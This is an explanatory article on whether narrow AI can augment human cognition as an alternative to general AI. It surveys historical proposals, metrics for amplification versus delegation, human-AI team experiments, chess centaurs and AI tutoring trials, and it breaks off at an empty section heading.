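# Narrow AI for augmenting human cognition: technical feasibility and development incentives

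## What the proposal is and how augmentation is measured

Cognitive augmentation is the use of technology, such as writing or search engines, to improve how people perceive, remember, learn and reason. The proposal is to direct AI development toward narrow systems that improve human thought, and to build fully general, autonomous AI later or not at all. Its supporters hope to gain much of what people want from advanced AI, such as faster medical research, without creating machines that act on their own and whose aims nobody can be sure of. The alignment problem is the problem of making a very capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. Holding off on general AI postpones the need to solve this problem, and augmentation might make people better able to solve it.

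It is possible to support one half of the proposal without the other. Many researchers want AI that helps people think but don't want to stop anyone from building other kinds of AI. *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, an article in a psychology journal, calls for AI that extends human cognition, but it would still use large data-driven systems, combined with models grounded in cognitive science. Conversely, a person can favour a halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time, and expect little from augmentation. Some want both, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

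### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI does one kind of task, however well it does it. A chess engine that can beat every living player is still narrow, because it cannot help with a tax return. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence would do nearly all of it far better than the best humans. The contrast between narrow and general programs is almost as old as the field. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) noted that programs for chess and theorem-proving could already rival people "in restricted areas", and that a newer program, the "general problem solver", might remove some of the restrictions.

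"Narrow" can describe either the model or its use, though, and the proposal changes a good deal depending on which is meant. A decoder, the trained model that turns recorded brain activity into words, movements or commands, is itself narrow. It has learned only that conversion and cannot be instructed to write a business plan. In other cases, a general model is put to a narrow use, as when a company instructs a large language model to give only algebra hints and sells it as a tutor. The tutor is narrow for the student, but the underlying model is still general. With other instructions it could write software or work as an agent, pursuing a goal through many steps without a human choosing each one.

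A restricted tutor of this kind can exist only after somebody has built the general model. That hardly matters to a teacher who only wants the class to learn algebra, but it is central for someone who wants general AI left unbuilt. Since general models are already in daily use, "unbuilt" can now refer only to systems more capable or more autonomous than current ones. Supporters of the proposal often prefer tool AI, which answers questions or computes results for a human who makes the decisions, though people have long disputed whether such systems would remain tools.

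### Where the idea comes from

The cyberneticist Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, treated problem-solving as selection and intelligence as picking the answer from the possibilities. A machine could therefore do far more selecting than the person who started it, much as a steam engine delivers far more power than the stoker who feeds it.

Four years later Licklider described a partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results while computers do the routine work in between. He thought machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking after a period of partnership that might last 10 years or 500.

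In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) widened the focus from the machine to the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language and methods. He thought few people's effectiveness was limited by their native intelligence, so redesigning this system could bring large gains without improving anyone's brain.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) presented amplifying human intelligence as an alternative to AI for reaching superhuman intellect. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought it would probably be much easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped to show that it was clearly safer, but could not, because an informal reviewer had pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite".

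In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) wrote that perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence is to enhance human biological cognition first, for instance by genetic engineering, so that more competent people would build the machines. He was less enthusiastic about brain implants in his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of the book, implants carry substantial health risks and have to compete with eyes and ears that already work very well, and the brain's bottlenecks are probably elsewhere.

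None of these authors asked anyone to leave general AI unbuilt. Ashby wanted the problem-solving machine, Licklider conceded that machines would dominate in the distant future, and Bostrom's sequence ends in machine superintelligence. Vinge said explicitly that he did not want less money for AI research, and he thought a law against it would only ensure that someone else succeeded first. The case for restricting general AI therefore has to rest on newer arguments than the long-standing case for augmenting human cognition.

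### Five means, and where each one acts

Engelbart described a person as a chain in which information enters through limited senses, the mind processes it (partly without awareness), and the person acts on the world through limited motor channels. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) divides the processing step into attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. Five technologies act on different parts of the chain.

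AI assistants work outside the brain. They change the information a person receives, for example by providing a summary in place of forty papers, and they take over some of the reasoning and drafting that follow. There is a lot of work for them to take over. In 1957 Licklider logged his own working hours as a researcher and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form.

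AI teaching works on understanding and memory, and the gain ought to remain when the machine is off.

A brain-computer interface records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or both. Interfaces that record act at the motor end. They record activity while a person tries to speak or move, and a decoder turns it into words or movement without using the person's muscles. This helps the person express a thought but does not in itself improve the thought. Interfaces that stimulate act at the sensory end when they supply artificial sight or touch, or in the middle when they target regions involved in attention and memory. In closed-loop stimulation, the device sets the timing or strength of the pulses based on brain activity measured at that moment.

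In AI-guided biology, researchers would use AI models of the brain and the genome to find drugs or genetic changes that improve the brain tissue every step depends on, rather than any single step.

These means also differ in breadth. Bostrom and Roache reported in 2009 that drugs and other biomedical methods typically improved performance on a laboratory test by 10 to 20 per cent, while memory techniques could improve performance on a specific memorization task by 1,000 per cent or more. They concluded that external tools generally give large gains on a narrow range of tasks, while biomedical methods give small gains on a wide range. For example, a drug that improves working memory helps with every task that uses it, but a trick for memorizing digits helps only with digits. An assistant running on general AI is an exception because it is an external tool with a wide range, and anyone who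 insists on strictly narrow models gives up that range.

### Augmentation and delegation

All five means could make a person more capable, but some could also leave the person idle. Augmentation is a lasting or repeatable gain in what a person can think, learn or decide, with the person still contributing. Delegation is handing the thinking to the AI, so that the result no longer depends on the person's ability. For example, two radiologists with the same software may produce identical reports on most days, even if they use it differently. One reads each scan, compares that reading with the AI's, and works out the reason for any difference, while the other signs whatever the software proposes.

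Earlier writers did not distinguish augmentation from delegation in this way. Ashby illustrated amplification with a man who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green over Brown is one bit of selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is 15.6 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). The man's one bit has led to nearly sixteen, so selection has increased. Yet the search would go equally well whoever gave the order, so it is mostly delegation in the sense used here. Engelbart located the amplified intelligence in the whole system of person, tools and training, which can improve even while the person gets worse at working alone.

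Engelbart's more relaxed standard has some merit. Few people think less of an engineer who cannot extract a square root by hand. The stricter standard is useful where the person must catch the AI's mistakes or manage without it. It also fits this proposal better, since the proposal depends heavily on people becoming more able, not just better equipped.

*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a workshop of 56 researchers and designers in Yokohama, draws a related distinction between designs. It adopts the term "process-oriented" for AI support that helps users through the difficulties of a task so that they solve it themselves, as opposed to AI that solves the task from end to end. Users with process-oriented support reason forward towards an answer, whereas users who are given an answer have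 to reason backward from it, which makes over-reliance more likely. A tool of either design might still leave its users better or worse off, so its effect on them has to be measured.

### The amplification index and the drift rate

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a set of measures for the purpose, of which two do most of the work. They start from three scores on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone, and the pair together. Their amplification index is

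*index = (joint score − best single score) / best single score*

where the best single score is the higher of the person's and the AI's. A positive index means that the pair beats both of its members. The other measure concerns unaided performance, how well the person does with the AI switched off, at two different times:

*drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests*

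Di Santi and Florida count a case as genuine amplification, their word for augmentation, only if the index is positive and the drift rate is zero or higher.

Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on a set of diagnostic problems, the AI scores 80, and the two together score 84. The index is (84 − 80) / 80, or +5%. The person is adding something, because the pair would score only 80 if the person just passed on the AI's answers. Six months later, the person takes an equally hard test without the AI and scores 54. The drift rate is (54 − 60) / 6, or −1 point a month. If the AI still scores 80 and the pair still scores 84, the index is still +5%, and an employer who tracks only the joint score will not notice that the person has become worse at solving the problems alone.

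Claims about augmentation are hard to compare without knowing which baseline they use. A joint score of 84 is a 40% improvement on the person's unaided 60, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it as such. If the pair had scored 78, the person would still have done 30% better than alone, but the index would be −2.5%, and anyone who cared only about the answers would do better to use the AI alone.

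On tests with a fixed maximum score, a better AI also lowers the highest value the index can reach. If the maximum is 100, the index can reach at most +25% with an AI that scores 80, and about +5% with one that scores 95. A falling index on such tests may therefore show only that the AI has improved.

The same problem affects a third measure in the framework, the dependency ratio, which is the AI's score divided by the joint score. In the example it is 80/84, or 0.95. Di Santi and Florida label anything from 0.8 to 1.0 "AI-dominated", though they warn that the bands are rough guides. Their worked case, with a person at 0.70, an AI at 0.80 and a pair at 0.92, has a healthy index of +15% but still falls in that band, at 0.87. Whenever the AI is the stronger partner, the ratio equals 1 divided by (1 + index), so it adds no information about who contributed what. An AI that scores above 80 out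 of 100 will get the label however hard its human partner works, because the joint score cannot exceed 100.

Di Santi and Florida have tested their measures only in simulation, with 1,000 problem-solvers who used an AI always, half the time or never, and who learned from a task about fifty times more slowly when the AI helped with it. Across 2,640 combinations of settings, the index never rose above zero. This was almost inevitable, because in the model a problem-solver with AI help performs at the AI's level and no higher. When they added a term that let human skill raise the assisted score, the index turned positive in 556 of 1,215 runs, but in none where the AI's reliability was 0.9. Both results follow largely from the model's assumptions. They show that the measures can classify cases, which is all Di Santi and Florida expect of them. The two say that studies of real people still have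 to supply the numbers.

In the simulation, problem-solvers who always used the AI ended with almost no skill of their own, yet their average drift rate in the final stretch was −0.0004, with a standard deviation about ten times that size. This was practically indistinguishable from the rate for those who never used the AI, probably because those who always used it had almost no skill left to lose by then. In such a study, a drift rate near zero is therefore reassuring only if the first unaided test took place before participants began using the AI.

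## AI assistants: when a person with AI beats either alone

The most common form of augmentation today is an assistant that a person consults while working, usually a chatbot that runs on a general language model. Most studies find that people do better with an assistant than without one. Di Santi and Florida's amplification index is a harder test, because the person and AI together must also do better than the AI alone.

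### The working loop

When a person works with an AI assistant, the person frames the problem, the AI proposes an answer, the person judges it, and someone uses the result. The cycle then repeats.

A person has to know enough about a problem to frame it well and ask for the right thing. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study of students who debugged machine-learning code with an AI. Those who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better. The others asked open-ended questions and followed the AI down unproductive paths. People can also ask the AI to frame the problem. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically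 supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

The proposing step needs a model that is competent at the problem and, ideally, makes different mistakes from the person. The obvious failure is a wrong answer stated confidently. An AI suggestion can also do harm if it comes too early in a search for ideas, because users tend to fixate on it.

To judge an AI's answer, a person needs some basis for doubt that does not come from the AI. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists compare the output of AI-written code with what they expect from their knowledge of the data and the field. Some first run the code on a small sample so that they can inspect the result directly. A person without such expectations has little to compare the output with. People can err by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. The scientists in the ChatGPT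 study asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests, though more often when a request called for greater expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

The last step, testing, depends on things outside the conversation, such as laboratory time or patients for a trial. If the AI produces proposals faster than anyone can test them, the extra ones wait.

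### The arithmetic of joint gain

The judging step determines whether the pair beats the AI, and a simple model shows how good the judge has to be. The model uses a question with two possible answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant. The person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. Their errors are assumed to be independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first column of figures below. The second column is for an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time.

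| Per 100 cases | AI right 90% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 79.2 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 19.8 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 0.8 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0.2 |
| Joint score, choosing at random when they disagree | 85 | 89.5 |
| Joint score, choosing perfectly when they disagree | 98 | 99.8 |
| Share of disagreements to get right to beat the AI | over 69% | over 96% |

The person and the weaker AI disagree in 26 cases out of 100. If the person settles those cases by tossing a coin, the joint score is 85, which is better than the person alone but five points worse than the AI alone. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would raise the score to 98.

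Write *p* for the person's accuracy, *a* for the AI's, and *s* for the share of disagreements in which the person picks the right side. Then

*joint score = pa + s × [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]*

and the pair beats the AI only if

*s > a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]*

The right-hand side is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, here 18 out of 26, or 69 per cent. A person who always sided with the AI would get that share right, but the two together would be no more accurate than the AI alone.

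With the 99 per cent AI, the threshold rises to 96 per cent and the largest possible gain shrinks to 0.8 percentage points. The person still disagrees with the AI about 21 times in 100, but is right in only about one of every 26 disagreements, and has to pick out that one while accepting the AI's answer in the rest.

If the AI's answer stands unless the person overrides it, each correct override adds one case to the joint score and each wrong one subtracts one. Overrides therefore raise the score only if more than half of them are correct. A cautious person who overrides the 90 per cent accurate AI in five cases out of 100, and is right in four of them, raises the score to 93.

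It is generous to assume that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may make the same mistakes, since they draw on the same publications and data and share a field's usual assumptions. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, but the person is right on only half the cases the AI gets wrong. The best possible joint score then falls from 98 to 95 per cent, and the share of disagreements they must resolve correctly to beat the AI alone rises from 69 to 75 per cent.

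The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the person only chooses between two finished answers. In a conversation, the person and the AI might reach an answer that neither had at the start.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

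The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. If the errors were independent, participants chose the right answer in about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI, and needed 69 per cent to match the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the two together 90.

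Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another, simpler cause may be that the person had the final say in over 95 per cent of the systems. People who start from their own answer have a good default only if they are better at the task than the AI.

Results also depended on the kind of task. On decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options, person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but, with only 34 results, not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro's team think that creation tasks let the AI fill in routine parts while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, person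 and AI each made the whole decision, so one of them was redundant.

These experiments mostly predate current language models, and there were early signs that the result might weaken. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they included only peer-reviewed work,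 so the newest models are probably scarce in the sample. But newer models are stronger, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect that a stronger AI would make the person's intervention more useful.

Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, a setup the first review had found in only three experiments. This result fits the explanation for creation tasks, but the analysis was exploratory, and the studies may have differed in other ways.

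The main evidence that a person with AI can beat either alone comes from conversations with language models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o 71 per cent and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39 per cent. People working with either model did better than the person or the model alone, gaining an estimated 24 points from GPT-4o and 16 from Llama. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot just have been copying its answers.

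Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received fixed advice with explanations and no chance to reply. These people achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Dialogue therefore seems to provide some benefit that people don't get from just deciding whether to accept fixed advice.

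Working well with an AI was also partly a separate skill from solving problems alone. The highest estimate of the correlation between the two was 0.64. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI might have or need got better answers from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. If that skill can be taught, training people to work with AI could raise joint scores without changing the model.

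Both models in the dialogue data date from 2024. GPT-4o alone missed 29% of the questions, and a frontier model of late 2026 would probably miss very few of the same questions. Testing whether dialogue still helps would require harder questions, and Riedl and Weidmann's data include none that are hard for current models.

Results were less encouraging in forecasting, with a somewhat newer model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted how new ventures would do. It reports no gain from combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from any other human-model pairing. Again, the people and models did not converse, and only their finished predictions were combined.

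Laboratory studies may also understate what practised users can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help participants learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies with feedback showed somewhat better joint results, though the evidence is tentative. A doctor who learns the outcome of each case can work out when to overrule the software, which study participants cannot do without feedback.

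### Chess teams

Chess players have the longest experience of this kind of partnership. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played an "advanced chess" match against Veselin Topalov in which both players consulted computers. They tied 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 when they played without computers shortly before. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an open "freestyle" tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later argued that a weak player who worked well with a computer could beat a strong player who worked with one less well. Teams of humans and computers became known as centaurs.

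The advantage did not last. As chess engines improved, a human who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong, and by the late 2010s a top engine alone played at least as well as a centaur. Correspondence chess still allows players to consult engines, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

The history of chess supports both sides. Human players could still improve on a machine's play for years after machines had overtaken the best of them, as the arithmetic predicts when the machine still makes mistakes that a person can recognise. But chess has a fixed goal and a clear result, so engines could improve until few such mistakes were left. The same may not happen in work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

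### Designs that keep the person contributing

Some designers have tried to give the person a larger role from the start. In 2023 a group of alignment researchers proposed "cyborgism", a way to speed up their own research without building autonomous research assistants. They wanted to use base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such a model produces many plausible continuations and has no stable aim of its own, so the person supplies the aim. The main example was Loom, a program that displays alternative continuations as a branching tree. The user reads several branches, deletes the bad ones, edits the promising ones and generates more from any point.

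Supporters of cyborgism argued on safety grounds that every fix that makes a language model better at working independently also brings it closer to being a dangerous agent. Critics replied that nobody knew how to tell whether the person was still in control. They also expected fully autonomous systems to overtake cyborgs because the human would slow the work down. Some supporters accepted this and hoped to get useful work done first. Heavy users also described losing sleep and becoming so immersed that generated text felt like their own thought. The case for cyborgism rests largely on users' personal reports, and companies have meanwhile moved toward agents.

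The process-oriented tools at the 2025 workshop in Yokohama also leave the solution to the user, but most start from ordinary AI systems and change what they do. Tankelevitch and colleagues arrange the tools by how directly they act on the user's thinking. The most direct challenge the user. In one design study, an AI agent asked designers reflective questions while they worked and helped them plan and break down the task. Other tools give the user a structure for making sense of material, or present it in another form, and a last group influences thinking through emotion and motivation.

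Such tools could strengthen the person's two steps, framing and judging. For example, a prompt to write down an answer before seeing the AI's would make the person's errors more independent. But prompts can't supply knowledge that the person lacks, and each question takes time to answer. Users in a hurry may choose a tool that just gives them the answer. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-automator" for one of three kinds of business user who are all nominally "in the loop". It argues that the effects on performance and skills differ profoundly among the three.

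### Evidence from research work

Supporters of augmentation want to speed up scientific research more than any other work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) combines a survey of over 600 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

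The scientists also reported a backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying AI output and a shift toward safer questions. Of the steps in the loop, proposing now takes little effort, but judging and using still take a lot. As Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet be good at. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which employs several of the researchers, sells one of the tools. The time saved also doesn't show whether a scientist with AI does better science than either would alone.

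The most useful finding for the narrow-AI proposal may be that the scientists used specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures or forecast the weather, about as much as coding assistants. General language models helped with many tasks, particularly coding and writing, while specialised models made predictions and ran simulations, with little overlap. Narrow AI is therefore already well established in research, but it has not replaced general AI.

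*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a more demanding part of research, the choice of experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A person or a model proposed one experiment at a time. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments and reported the results, so programming skill did not affect the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one high-end chip.

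Twenty-four recruited experts attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt was the standard. To reach the same score, that attempt needed 2.3 times as much computation as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

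The experts in TasteVal had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help. TasteVal therefore provides only two of the three scores that the amplification index needs, and does not show whether an expert with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone. The expert might contribute better judgement about which improvements are real. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. A laboratory could probably narrow this gap by adding an instruction to the model's prompt.

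The experts' submissions were not obviously more original than the models' either. A model-based classification of 540 of the models' final submissions found no component new to the literature in those or in the experts' submissions. Most submissions from each group adjusted or combined known methods, and only a few altered a method itself.

The problems suited machines partly because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Frontier research often lacks such a score, so somebody has to decide what counts as progress.

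### What is left for the person

If models can propose answers and choose experiments, people might still contribute by choosing the question. Models still look weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

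These results support a lasting human role less strongly than they seem to. *IdeaTaste* rewards agreement with people, so a model with better but unusual taste would score badly. Researchers also disagree among themselves. For a test of 92 pairs of safety-research proposals, Anthropic estimated that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answers only 77 per cent of the time. Both comparisons also describe only the models of 2026. On TasteVal, GPT-4, from 2023, needed about thirty times as much computation as the experts. Three years later, the best model needed less than half as much. Problem selection could improve in the same way, although it will be harder to train because its results take years to arrive.

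A stronger argument for lasting complementarity requires only that people and AI make different errors, even if people are no better than the AI at anything on average. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 scholars and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers go with discussion of race or gender inequality, and to explain why. On the simpler predictions about race, individual people and models scored about the same, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers pooled each group's predictions, the human score rose to 0.58 and the models' to only 0.48, because the scholars' errors differed more from one another and so more of them cancelled out. The scholars' explanations also varied more. Less than a third of them fell into a common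 cluster, compared with at least 92 per cent of the models' explanations.

Better models would not automatically remove this advantage, since every copy of a highly accurate AI can still have the same blind spots. But on the hardest predictions about race, the individual models were about three times as accurate as the individual scholars, and pooling did not close the gap. The advantage also depends on combining the views of many independent thinkers, so it does not extend to one person with an assistant. If all 73 scholars had consulted the same model first, their predictions might have lost much of the variety that made pooling them useful. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite evidence that groups who work with AI converge on fewer ideas. An institution that wanted to keep this benefit would have to make people form their own views before they consult the AI, and accept the delay.

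Others expect people to keep a role by doing some parts of a job themselves, without ever having to judge the AI's answer. *AutoAnalysis* gives this some support. With general AI, this lasts only while the person does some part better or more cheaply, and a thirtyfold difference in cost makes that less likely. A narrow system cannot do the other parts, so its user would go on contributing however good it became at its own task, but the two together might achieve less than a general AI working alone.

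## What people can still do when the AI is switched off

The score a person and an AI achieve together can stay high whether the person's unaided performance rises or falls. An AI that teaches should raise unaided performance, but one that does the work people would have learned from may lower it.

### Guided practice and offloading

A good tutor sets a problem slightly beyond what the student can already do and lets the student try it. The attempt shows what the student has misunderstood, the tutor responds to that mistake, and the student tries again. Computer programs taught algebra and other school subjects this way long before language models, and some reviews found that students learned about as much from these programs as from human tutors. A language model can also answer the student's questions in almost any subject.

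An AI can also do the exercise, and a student who copies its answer does not have to recall the method, attempt it or find a mistake. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model a student who divides effort between reading and writing an essay. In their model, an AI tutor makes each minute of reading more productive. But if the AI writes the essay, the student misses the practice in writing and has less reason to read, because knowing more no longer improves the essay.

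### Tutoring trials

In a trial published in 2025, Kestin and colleagues randomly assigned fewer than 200 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard to learn a topic either in class or in their rooms with a tutor that ran on ChatGPT. The groups swapped the next week. The trial took place in autumn 2023. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, judging by short tests before and after each lesson. The class was a demanding comparison because students there worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. Kestin's team had given the tutor the correct solutions and instructed it to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first. But the trial covered only two lessons, and staff supervised the AI sessions over video, so it does not show whether students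 would use such a tutor on their own initiative.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 2,383 students and new questions modelled on the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Students took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test unaided. Those with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95 per cent interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. Students with human tutors gained 0.58 points more on average than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent overall, though not on the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, while a human tutor typically costs $75 an hour.

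Some of the gain in the trial may come from practice rather than from the tutoring itself. Students with a tutor also spent the hour practising GRE questions, and no group practised without a tutor.

Two smaller trials found gains from chatbots with few restrictions. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test immediately afterwards than the other group, which averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

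In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students in Berlin studied an economics textbook for 25 minutes before a test. Those who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

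AI can also improve teaching by choosing the exercises. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a five-month programming course with 1,047 students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which gave guidance but no direct answers. For one group, an algorithm set the difficulty of each problem based on the student's code and conversations with the chatbot, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without digital devices, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*. The algorithm is narrow, since it only picks the next problem. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial does not show whether the chatbot itself helped.

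Narrow systems can also teach manual skills. In surgical simulators, they assess trainees' technique and correct it as they operate. The review *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* found three randomized trials with a total of 281 medical students. A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, found no difference between AI and expert teaching on one measure of skill and a small advantage for AI on another, though the evidence for that advantage was weak. The AI also seemed to distract trainees more than expert teaching did.

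### What game-playing programs have taught experts

These tutors all taught things that people already knew. Programs that play Go and chess better than any human might be able to teach the best experts something new.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals were soon studying with programs of similar strength. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

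Professionals compete without a computer, so these are gains in unaided performance. They lasted for years. However, the study had no comparison group because any professional could use the programs. A program also did the scoring, so part of the improvement may come from players memorising computer openings.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new ideas directly from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned chess by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers treated a direction in this space as a candidate concept if it separated the line of play AlphaZero selected from worse lines it had evaluated, and they favoured directions that involved few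 of the numbers.

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for novelty and teachability. They counted a concept as novel if it fitted patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than patterns in human games. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

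In the human test, four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on several concepts, studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each round had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra puzzle solved. The study had no comparison group that tried both rounds without the lesson, and it did not test whether the players went on to win more games. The study is still some of the most direct evidence that a narrow system can pass on knowledge that people did not already have.

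### Trials in which people learned less

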